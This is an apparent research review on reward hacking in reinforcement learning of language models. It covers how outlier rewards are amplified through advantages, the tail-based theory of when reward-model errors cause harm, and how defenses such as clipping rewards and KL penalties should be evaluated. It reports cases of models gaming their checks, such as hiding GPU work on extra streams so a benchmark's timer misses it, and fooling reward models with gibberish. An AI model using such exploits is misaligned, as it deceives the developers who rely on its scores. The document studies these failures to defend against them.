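# Suppressing Unusually High Rewards and Advantages as a Defense Against Reward Hacking

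## How advantages steer training and how flawed rewards get exploited

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. AI developers use it in the later stages of building a language model, once the model can write fluent text. The model answers a prompt, and a program or another neural network grades the answer.

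Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on a proxy reward, a score that approximates the true reward. The true reward is what the designers want, and usually nobody can measure it during training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider three sources of proxy rewards: reward models, which are networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers; fixed rules, such as a check that the final number matches the answer key; and language models that act as judges. Where the proxy is inaccurate, a bad answer can score very high, and it may then outscore every other attempt by a wide margin. Some defenses therefore treat extreme scores as suspect and shrink, cap, discard or reverse them. Judging these defenses requires knowing how a score changes a model.

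### From reward to update

The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution. For a prompt $x$ it gives every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\phi(y|x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training tries to raise the average reward of the responses the policy produces:

$$J(\phi) = \sum_y \pi_\phi(y|x)\, r(x,y)$$

The gradient of $J$ is the direction in parameter space along which this average rises fastest. The reward of a given response doesn't depend on $\phi$; only its probability does. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ then turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own responses:

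$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y|x) \,\right]$$

This is the policy gradient, and its appeal is that we can estimate it by sampling. We draw some responses, score them, find the change in the model's parameters that would make each response more likely, and multiply that change by the response's score. We don't need to know how the score was produced, so it can come from a stopwatch as well as from a neural network.

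Raw scores make for a noisy estimate, though. If every reward on a prompt lies between 90 and 100, every response gets a hard push upward, and the useful information sits in small differences between large pushes. So practitioners subtract a baseline $b(x)$, an estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt. What remains is the advantage, $A = r - b$: how much better this response scored than the policy usually does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why the subtraction is harmless. Probabilities always sum to one, so the baseline's contribution to the gradient averages out to zero, and only the noise changes. For $K$ sampled responses the update becomes

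$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_j\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_j|x)$$

Everything the update takes from the grade of response $j$ is in the single number $A_j$. Its sign sets the direction: positive makes the response likelier, negative makes it rarer. Its size sets the strength, so an advantage of 8 pushes eight times as hard as an advantage of 1. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put this in a formula. After a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of response $j$ changes by about $\eta A_j \|\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_j|x)\|^2$. The step size is positive and a squared length can't be negative, so only $A_j$ can turn the change around. (This looks at one response's term by itself. Responses share parameters, and a push on one moves others too.)

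Training suffers when advantages have the wrong sign. In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on grade-school math problems and flipped the sign of a random fraction of the advantages. Accuracy fell steadily as the fraction grew, and flipping just 5% of the signs lowered it by about 4%. These flips were random, but exploits (responses that score high because of a flaw in the proxy reward) have a more systematic effect, as the worked example below shows.

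### Where the baseline comes from

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm behind much of the early work on training language models from human feedback. PPO takes its baseline from a learned value function, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come. In a language model, this network makes a prediction at every token (a word or piece of a word) and is trained to match the rewards that actually arrive. The advantage is roughly the outcome minus the prediction, so each token has its own. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, typically to within 20% of 1, which limits how far one batch moves the policy but does not change the advantage.

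The value function is usually another model about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which doesn't use one. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the paper's main run, and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts the baseline from each response's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and assigns that advantage to every token in the response. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division. In both versions, every reward in the group contributes to the baseline, so one outlier changes the advantage of every response.

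Both algorithms often come with a KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point, and the penalty charges for that movement at a rate $\beta$. PPO-style training of language models subtracts the charge from the reward, token by token, while GRPO adds it to the loss. The reasoning is that a reward model learned from answers the initial model wrote, so its scores deserve the most trust close to home. (Schulman and colleagues tested a KL penalty as well, but they measured it from the policy one update earlier. That limits the speed of travel and leaves the total distance open.)

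The KL penalty doesn't distinguish between movement toward better answers and movement toward exploits. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write programs for graphics chips. Long training made the model produce gibberish, so they tried adding the penalty at two strengths. It slowed learning and did not make training more stable. Ackermann and colleagues likewise describe the penalty as slowing training, sometimes without improving performance, and note that some recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped it. They add that dropping it risks reward hacking when the score comes from a reward model or a language-model judge. These findings raise the suspicion that the penalty, though a standard safeguard, makes training safer mostly by reducing how much the model learns.

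### Reward hacking in a real training run

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, as a phenomenon where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. It also examined when a proxy is safe, meaning that raising it can never lower the true reward. If all randomized policies are allowed, this holds only when one of the two reward functions is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a training target. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from the more practical case of a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of an ordinary base policy. Optimizing such a proxy can break the correlation and leave the true reward lower than it was at the start of training. During a run, reward hacking appears as a proxy reward that keeps rising while the true reward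 stalls or falls.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) documented a clear case of reward hacking in *CUDA-L1*. They trained a language model to write fast CUDA code, which runs on Nvidia's graphics chips. The reward was the speedup, calculated as the running time of a reference program divided by that of the model's program. The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 workloads whose timer records a start and an end on the chip's main stream, which is a queue of work. The model's programs began to open additional streams and do the computing there, so the timer missed the time that work took.

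Of the 250 programs, 82 used this trick, and the overall reported speedup reached 18 times. The actual computation was no faster. Li and colleagues then changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish and added several other safeguards. Their final model averaged a speedup of 3.12 times, with a median of 1.42.

Baronio and colleagues offer an explanation for how a trick like that spreads through a third of the output. In their own early runs, a smaller model copied the reference program instead of writing a new one. They argue that when a model is too weak to produce correct programs, the hacked ones are likely the only samples with a positive reward, and they get "disproportionately reinforced due to advantage normalization".

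Such exploits still occur in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write GPU code. Checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%), and 100 of the exploits hid work on extra streams in the same way. The agents were being tested, not trained, so the figure is evidence that models find such exploits but little evidence of how fast training would amplify them.

### Eight responses to one prompt

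To illustrate the amplification, suppose a policy gives eight responses to one prompt. Seven are honest, meaning that their scores reflect their quality, and they score 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7. The eighth is an exploit that scores 10 but has no true value.

The rewards add up to 12.8, so the group average is 1.6. The last column of this table shows each reward minus that average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The column before it shows the advantages the honest responses would get without the exploit, when the average would be 0.4.

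| Response | Reward | Advantage without the exploit | Advantage with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Honest | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Honest | 0.3 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Honest | 0.4 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Honest | 0.5 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Honest | 0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Honest | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Exploit | 10 | n/a | +8.4 |

The update reinforces the exploit and discourages every honest response, including the three it would otherwise have encouraged. The best honest response is now pushed down three times as strongly as it would have been pushed up. It still leads the worst honest response by 0.6, but that gap is small next to the exploit's advantage of 8.4. Dividing by the standard deviation would shrink all eight advantages by the same factor without changing their signs.

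Suppose the policy can give only these eight responses, starts out giving each one an eighth of the time, and is updated once by multiplying each probability by $e^{A/10}$ and rescaling them to sum to one. The exploit goes from 12.5% to about 27%, while the best honest response drops to 10.7% and the worst to 10.1%. The next group of eight would contain about two exploits on average. These percentages are only an illustration, because a real language model has vastly more possible responses and shared parameters, but the direction carries over.

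The advantage calculation doesn't take into account why a score is high. *DeepSeekMath* describes this whole class of algorithms as treating the reward signal as fully trustworthy, even though it can't always be reliable. As an example, it cites a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning steps in which about 20% of the labels are wrong.

### The proposed defense

The defense is to assume that the 10 is probably an error and to cut its influence before it reaches the parameters. There are four places to do this:

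- The reward itself. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) puts speedups on a logarithmic scale and clips them, so that a program running 100 times faster earns no more than one running 16 times faster.
- The baseline and the scale. Kim replaces the group's average with its median, which a single outlier can barely move, and replaces the standard deviation with a similarly sturdy measure of spread.
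- The weight of each response. Ono and colleagues reduce the weight of responses whose advantage would change sign if the reward model were slightly different. A high score is not what triggers the reduction; a fragile one is.
- The objective. The KL penalty belongs here. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalize the size of the gradient, on the argument that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward.

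Any of these can make a training run look calmer without stopping the exploit. Multiplying every advantage in the example by 0.1 cuts the exploit's push from 8.4 to 0.84, but it also cuts the honest responses' pushes by the same factor. This has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so the run arrives at roughly the same place after about ten times as many steps. Shrinking only the exploit's reward is more promising, but as long as the exploit still has the highest reward in its group, its advantage stays positive and every update makes it more likely.

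Suppressing high scores can also hold back legitimate work. If the response that scored 10 had been a real breakthrough, every number in the table would be the same. A model trained by Li and colleagues made such a breakthrough on a KernelBench task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. It found that it could skip the full multiplication and scale the entries directly, which made the program 64 times faster. This real speedup was larger than the fake average of 18. One of their safeguards, a clip on the standardized reward, holds back "any single high-reward solution, whether legitimate or not". A defense based only on how high the score is treats both kinds of outlier alike, so it protects the policy only if it suppresses exploits more than legitimate progress.

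## When an unusually high reward signals an error

Suppressing unusually high rewards makes sense if they are wrong more often than ordinary ones. They plausibly are, but this depends on how common exploits are, how high they score, and how often honest responses score just as high.

### What the size of a score reveals

Suppose honest rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One response in 10,000 is an exploit, and exploits have rewards centered on 4 with the same standard deviation. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a response with reward $r$ is an exploit. They are the odds before anyone saw the score, multiplied by how much likelier an exploit is than an honest response to get that score:

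$$\frac{P(\text{exploit}\mid r)}{P(\text{honest}\mid r)} = \frac{1}{9999}\cdot\frac{e^{-(r-4)^2/2}}{e^{-r^2/2}} = \frac{e^{4r-8}}{9999}$$

Both kinds of response are equally likely to get a reward of 2, so the chance of an exploit stays at 0.01% there. Each additional point of reward multiplies the odds of an exploit by about 55. The table shows the chance of an exploit at each reward, along with two variations.

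| Reward | Exploits center on 4 | Exploits center on 1 | Exploits center on 4 and are 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 36% |
| 4 | 23% | 0.3% | 97% |
| 5 | 94% | 0.9% | 99.9% |

If the rewards for exploits center on 1, the size of a reward is little help in identifying them, and a response scoring 4 is almost certainly an honest one that did well. The last column shows how the table might look after some training, once the policy has learned to produce the exploit more often. A reward of 3 was little cause for concern at the start, but in that column it is wrong about a third of the time.

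Even in the favorable first case, a cutoff only partly separates exploits from honest responses. A million responses would include 100 exploits. About 50 of those would score above 4, as would about 32 honest responses. Discarding everything above 4 would therefore miss about half the exploits, and roughly two in five of the discarded responses would be honest.

The example also assumes that honest responses almost never score 5, but they sometimes do, as when Li and colleagues' model honestly found a 64-fold speedup. Suppose one response in 10,000 is a real breakthrough, and rewards for breakthroughs are also centered on 4. The chance that a response scoring 5 is an exploit then drops from 94% to about 49%, and no score, however high, raises it above 50%.

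Learned reward models make errors at the top of their range. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, step-by-step answer to a math problem that scored higher than 99.8% of all responses and was wrong. The size of such errors depends on how developers train the reward model. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), when a standard reward model ranked the worse answer higher, the margin averaged 3.8 points and sometimes reached 20. Training on graded preferences ("slightly better", "much better") instead of binary choices cut the average to 0.5, with no error above 2.5. This resembles moving from the first column of the table toward the second. Smaller errors influence the policy less, but they are also harder to detect by size, so a defense would need some other signal. One candidate is how unusual a response's internal features are in the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward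 Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose features lie far from those of the initial policy's responses.

### Heavy and light tails

What a very high score means depends mostly on how fast the probability of large errors falls off. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked this out mathematically. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $x$, written $\bar F(x)$, shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

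$$\frac{\bar F(x)}{e^{-ax}} \to \infty \ \text{ as } x \text{ grows, for every rate } a>0$$

Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Two of their theorems generalize the Bayesian example. Both concern the average true reward of responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. Both assume that the error is independent of the true reward.

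When the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true reward of the selected responses falls back to that of an unselected response. An error of 1,000 is almost as likely as an error of 999, so one more point of true reward barely helps a response pass the threshold. The proof splits the possible values of $V$ into four regions. In the middle region the error's tail is too flat to change the distribution of $V$, and the other three regions are too improbable to matter.

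If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper bound, the average true reward instead grows without limit as the threshold rises. A standard normal error is about 15,000 times less likely to exceed 10 than to exceed 9, so a response with one more point of true reward is far more likely to reach a high threshold. The proof compares responses with a true reward below some level $c$ to those above $c+1$, and shows that the ratio of the first group to the second approaches zero as the threshold rises.

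### Why a KL penalty can fail

The tails of the reward distribution also matter in training with a KL penalty, even though it doesn't apply a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero.

To build one, pick a threshold $t$ and scale up everything above it until rewards that high occur with probability $c/t$. Each of those rewards is at least $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average. For large $t$ the KL divergence is approximately

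$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}$$

For a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount goes to zero as $t$ increases. Suppose the chance of a reward exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$, and the aim is to add 10 to the average. Making rewards above 1,000 happen 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Making rewards above a million happen once in 100,000 responses requires about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail $e^{-t}$, both would require about 10 nats.

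A second theorem shows that when the tail is light, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in the average. The way to achieve a given gain with the least KL divergence is to multiply each outcome's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the outcome's value. With a light tail, the average stays finite when this factor is mild, and the gain approaches zero as the KL divergence does.

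A third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. A model appends one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so every reweighting of finished responses corresponds to some policy. Together the theorems imply that when the true reward is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies with an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence, and a true reward no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

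These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a fixed level. In those runs, a policy with more severe exploits has to reduce its KL divergence elsewhere, either by exploiting less often or by giving worse answers the rest of the time. Once the proxy reward is large, giving worse answers lowers it much less than exploiting less often does.

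A fourth theorem shows that if error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit. That policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, which equals $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. Because the error is independent of the true reward, its factor, $e^{X/\beta}$, can't cancel the benefit of the true reward's factor, $e^{V/\beta}$.

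### Bounding each reward or only the average

The natural remedy is to bound the reward, but it matters where the bound is applied. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding each response's reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If no reward can exceed 10, a response the policy gives 1% of the time can add at most 0.1 to the average reward, so the construction above fails.

The limit has to apply to individual rewards before they are averaged, because a bound on the expected reward doesn't prevent extreme exploits. Suppose the policy's average reward is passed through a function that levels off, so that raising the average above about 10 gains nothing. The policy can reach 10 with one response in 100 that scores 1,000, or with one in a million that scores 10 million. With a heavy tail, the second option has the lower KL divergence, so the objective favors rarer and more extreme exploits and leaves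 the rest of the policy unchanged. Limiting individual rewards can also do harm when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its rewards were clipped.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chat model's text both looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

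Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3. The chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. That is far more divergence per unit of reward than in the exploits the theorem describes.

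They then built heavy-tailed errors on purpose. In one PPO run they took a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The run adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. The policy first wrote reasonable text with rather many "the"s and ended up writing almost nothing else, with a proxy reward above a billion. (They point out that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.)

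Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, ran a cleaner test of whether heavy tails themselves cause the harm. They raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, but under the 8th power a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. With these scores and a KL penalty, the score from a gold reward model (a stronger model that stands in for the true reward) rose and then collapsed, while the proxy score generally kept rising. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more strongly discourages making a few responses vastly more likely, the gold score usually rose and leveled off.

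They agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to attack a reward model under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavy upper tail. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a top-ranked reward model scored optimized gibberish above reference answers by GPT-5, but scored random tokens low. The light tails in the 2024 sampling tests, which used random or ordinary text, are therefore weak evidence of what a policy may find when it optimizes for the score.

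Light tails aren't sufficient, because the optimistic theorems also require the error to be independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate this. In their simple counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed, and only responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have any error, which is also normal but has a larger spread. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all very high scores come from mediocre responses, since only those can get a large boost, and stronger selection never raises the average true reward above about 1. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) saw the true reward decline under optimization even if the reward models were light-tailed.

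### Errors among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies where in the reward ranking errors do the most harm, setting aside how large they are. It assumes that the true rewards of the initial policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A function $f$ turns each true reward into a proxy reward and may change their order, but the proxy rewards are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Training finds the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. This policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its proxy reward.

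Under these assumptions the KL divergence doesn't depend on $f$ at all, because it depends only on how the proxy scores are spread. The average true reward does depend on it:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of a response with proxy reward $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight of such responses in the trained policy. The exponential concentrates the weight on the highest scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, responses in the top tenth of proxy scores make up 63% of the trained policy's responses, and those in the bottom tenth make up less than 0.01%. The average true reward is 0.5 before training, and the formula gives the following averages after training.

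| $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Correct ranking | Bottom half in reverse order | Top half in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Errors in the bottom half of the ranking barely reduce the true reward, but with errors in the top half, the true reward rises a little and then falls back to where it began, as usually happens in reward hacking. *Chasing the Tail* uses the same formula to show that ranking just the top 10% correctly brings the policy close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence, even if the rest of the ranking is wrong.

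The theory assumes that proxy rewards can't exceed 1 and that equally good responses always get equal scores, which rules out some of the problems described in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. It therefore covers misranked responses, but not a rare exploit that scores 10 when everything else scores below 1.

The experiments used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that one language model writes and another checks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues refined the rubrics by showing the writer pairs of answers, from either a good model or a great one, and asking what distinguished them. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and measured how often its answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. On medical questions, the trained model won 21.7% of comparisons with the initial rubrics, 22.4% after refinement on one pair of good answers, 26.5% after one pair of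 great answers and 34.4% after four varied pairs of great answers.

Refining the rubrics on great pairs mainly improved their accuracy on high-quality answers. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge on 40.3% of pairs of strong answers (counting ties as wrong) and 66.2% of pairs of weak ones. Refining on one great pair raised agreement on strong answers to 45.8% and barely changed it on weak ones. But higher accuracy on strong answers didn't always produce a better policy. Four varied pairs led to a better policy than four great pairs, even though their accuracy on strong answers was slightly lower (47.9% versus 49.2%). GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which may inflate the method's results. In longer runs, better rubrics delayed the decline in true quality but didn't prevent it.

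### A method that keeps the extremes

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They had a model write 10 programs for each of 164 coding problems, scored them with a reward model, grouped programs with similar scores, and calculated the share of correct programs in each group. Over ten repetitions, that share was consistent for groups with high or low scores but varied for groups in the middle. The pattern also appeared on two other coding benchmarks and two math benchmarks. Their explanation is that a response is easy to grade if it matches a known solution or contains an obvious mistake, and hard to grade if it takes a novel approach.

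Their method, PF-PPO, therefore trains more on the extremes. For each prompt, it samples several responses and ranks them by reward. One version keeps the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses, another the highest-ranked and a random other response, and a third only the highest-ranked. The table compares these versions with PPO trained on all the responses. $R^2$ measures how well a straight line predicts the groups' actual scores from their rewards, with 1 being perfect.

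| Responses kept | $R^2$ before RL | $R^2$ at the end of RL | HumanEval, % solved | LeetCode, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 0.876 | 80.2 | 29.8 |
| Best and worst | 0.952 | 0.946 | 82.4 | 30.4 |
| Best and random | 0.922 | 0.916 | 82.9 | 33.0 |
| Best only | 0.454 | 0.431 | 75.8 | 16.8 |

Keeping only the best responses left the model barely better than before reinforcement learning, when it solved 74.2% of HumanEval and 15.2% of LeetCode. Zhang, Shen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of bad examples, which the policy needs for contrast.

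These results are weaker evidence for trusting high scores than they seem. $R^2$ depends on the range of the data as well as on the accuracy of the rewards. Keeping both ends widens the range, which raises $R^2$, while keeping only the top narrows the range and lowers $R^2$. Filtering also helped on the math benchmark Ape210K, where the reward was a check against the correct answer and so had few errors to filter out. Accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 82.1% for PPO on single responses. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something else, perhaps comparing several responses to a prompt. Group averages also hide rare errors. Each repetition covered 1,640 programs, so an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 programs would usually not appear.

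Some wrong answers did receive high scores. One program for converting fractions to decimals mixed two correct approaches and misplaced a parenthesis, an error that Zhang, Shen and colleagues say even GPT-4 can hardly spot. Other researchers have found that preference scores above 0.8 are poorly calibrated, although PF-PPO's reward model looked dependable in that same range.

### How both findings can hold

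The two studies measure different kinds of accuracy. PF-PPO relies on telling the best of a policy's responses from the worst, which is fairly easy. *Chasing the Tail* is about the hard task of telling an excellent response from a merely great one. The low $R^2$ for the best-only filter fits both accounts, since the reward was a poor predictor of which top-scored responses were actually better.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found the same split in popular reward models. They asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a question with several equally correct answers. One leading reward model scored correct answers clearly above wrong ones in 83% of pairs, but gave two correct answers similar scores in only 25% of pairs. The answer "Novak Djokovic" scored −1.3, while "Robert Farah", who won the men's doubles, scored −19.3, slightly below a player who hadn't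 won. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a policy can learn such arbitrary preferences and exploit them. So although a top score is good evidence that a response is acceptable, it is poor evidence that the response is better than the runner-up.

"High reward" also refers to different responses in the two studies. In PF-PPO, it refers to the current policy's highest-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* tested high-reward accuracy on answers from a stronger model, which are closer to what the policy is supposed to produce after training. A reward model can be reliable on the first kind of response but not the second, and training gradually shifts the policy's responses from the first kind to the second.

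Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) formalize this argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, the best fit for the initial policy's responses is generally not the best fit for a later policy's, and more data from the initial policy doesn't fix that. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly found that reward models accurate on other models' outputs but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking.

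But drift doesn't always make a reward unreliable. In the PF-PPO experiments, $R^2$ hardly changed between the start and the end of training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language-model judge with calibrated probabilities graded a small model for 100 training steps, and the average reward it gave stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Those were fairly short runs on tasks with checkable answers, where developers can measure reliability on the policy's current outputs. Where they can't, a cutoff chosen before training may become wrong without their noticing, because how often exploits occur and how highly they score can both change as the policy learns.

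## How to tell less exploitation from slower learning

A defense that only slows training can look as if it prevents reward hacking. The true reward often rises before it falls, so a slower run will look better after the same number of steps. A fair comparison needs some measure of the true reward and has to account for how far each policy has moved from its starting point.

### The gold-model experiment

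Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got such a measure by replacing people with a reward model. This gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model only to evaluate the results.

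They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favorite. Either way, the gold score rose, peaked and fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

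The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ is how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ is how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. In the RL runs, larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

The RL curve shows how a comparison at equal steps can mislead. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grows in proportion to the steps. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, and that after the same number of steps an ordinary run has reached $d = 8$ and a run with half the learning rate has reached $d = 4$. Their gold scores under the formula are 1.35 and 1.78. The slower run is on the same curve and will be at 1.35 after twice as many steps, even though it appears to have avoided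 reward hacking at the time of the comparison.

Gao and colleagues found that the effect of a KL penalty was "akin to early stopping". They trained with several penalty strengths and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence, and the curves coincided. A stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the curve. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They caution that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters, and that PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy, which may itself reduce overoptimization.

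### The test

The frontier is the best true reward reached at each KL divergence. A defense reduces exploitation if it raises the frontier. If the defense only leaves the policy at an earlier point on the old frontier, stopping the undefended run sooner would have worked as well and used less compute.

This suggests comparing the methods in two ways. The first is to compare their true reward at equal KL divergence. The second is to train each method past its peak and compare their best checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Comparing them at equal training steps can supplement these comparisons but can't replace them.

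Both comparisons have weaknesses. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different kinds of optimizers, as Gao and colleagues warn. In their experiments, RL reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A large KL divergence can also come from changes that affect neither score, and a small one can accompany a large change in behavior, as with the rare, extreme exploits in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The best-checkpoint comparison avoids this problem, but someone has to identify the best checkpoint. In an experiment, the gold model can do this, ideally on separate prompts from those used for the final comparison. In ordinary training nobody sees the true reward, so slowing a run has some practical value because it gives developers more time to notice a decline, though a lower learning rate provides the same benefit.

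### Can the frontier move?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall outside PPO, in methods such as DPO, which train a policy directly on preference data without a separate reward model. The paper covers three such methods at three model sizes and seven penalty strengths. Runs with weak penalties often peaked within the first quarter of a pass through the data, so a comparison at the end of the pass would have missed their best models.

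More recently, Ackermann and colleagues found that the frontier can move when they used reference resets, in which the KL penalty periodically starts measuring distance from the current policy instead of the initial one. When they trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts, resets reached higher gold scores than any penalty strength they tried. The share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. On the strongest of the four models they tested, though, resets made almost no difference (82.0% versus 82.5%). In theory, resets should offer no advantage over a weaker penalty, because the best policy after $i$ resets is the same as the best policy under a single penalty of strength $\beta/i$.

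Their instruction-following experiments also complicate Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty is no better than early stopping. They stopped every run early, based on how often a language-model judge preferred the model's answers. Even so, a 3-billion-parameter model won 52.8% of comparisons when trained with a KL penalty and 44.2% without one. Smaller models also did better with the penalty. The finding is therefore a useful default assumption, but it doesn't always hold.

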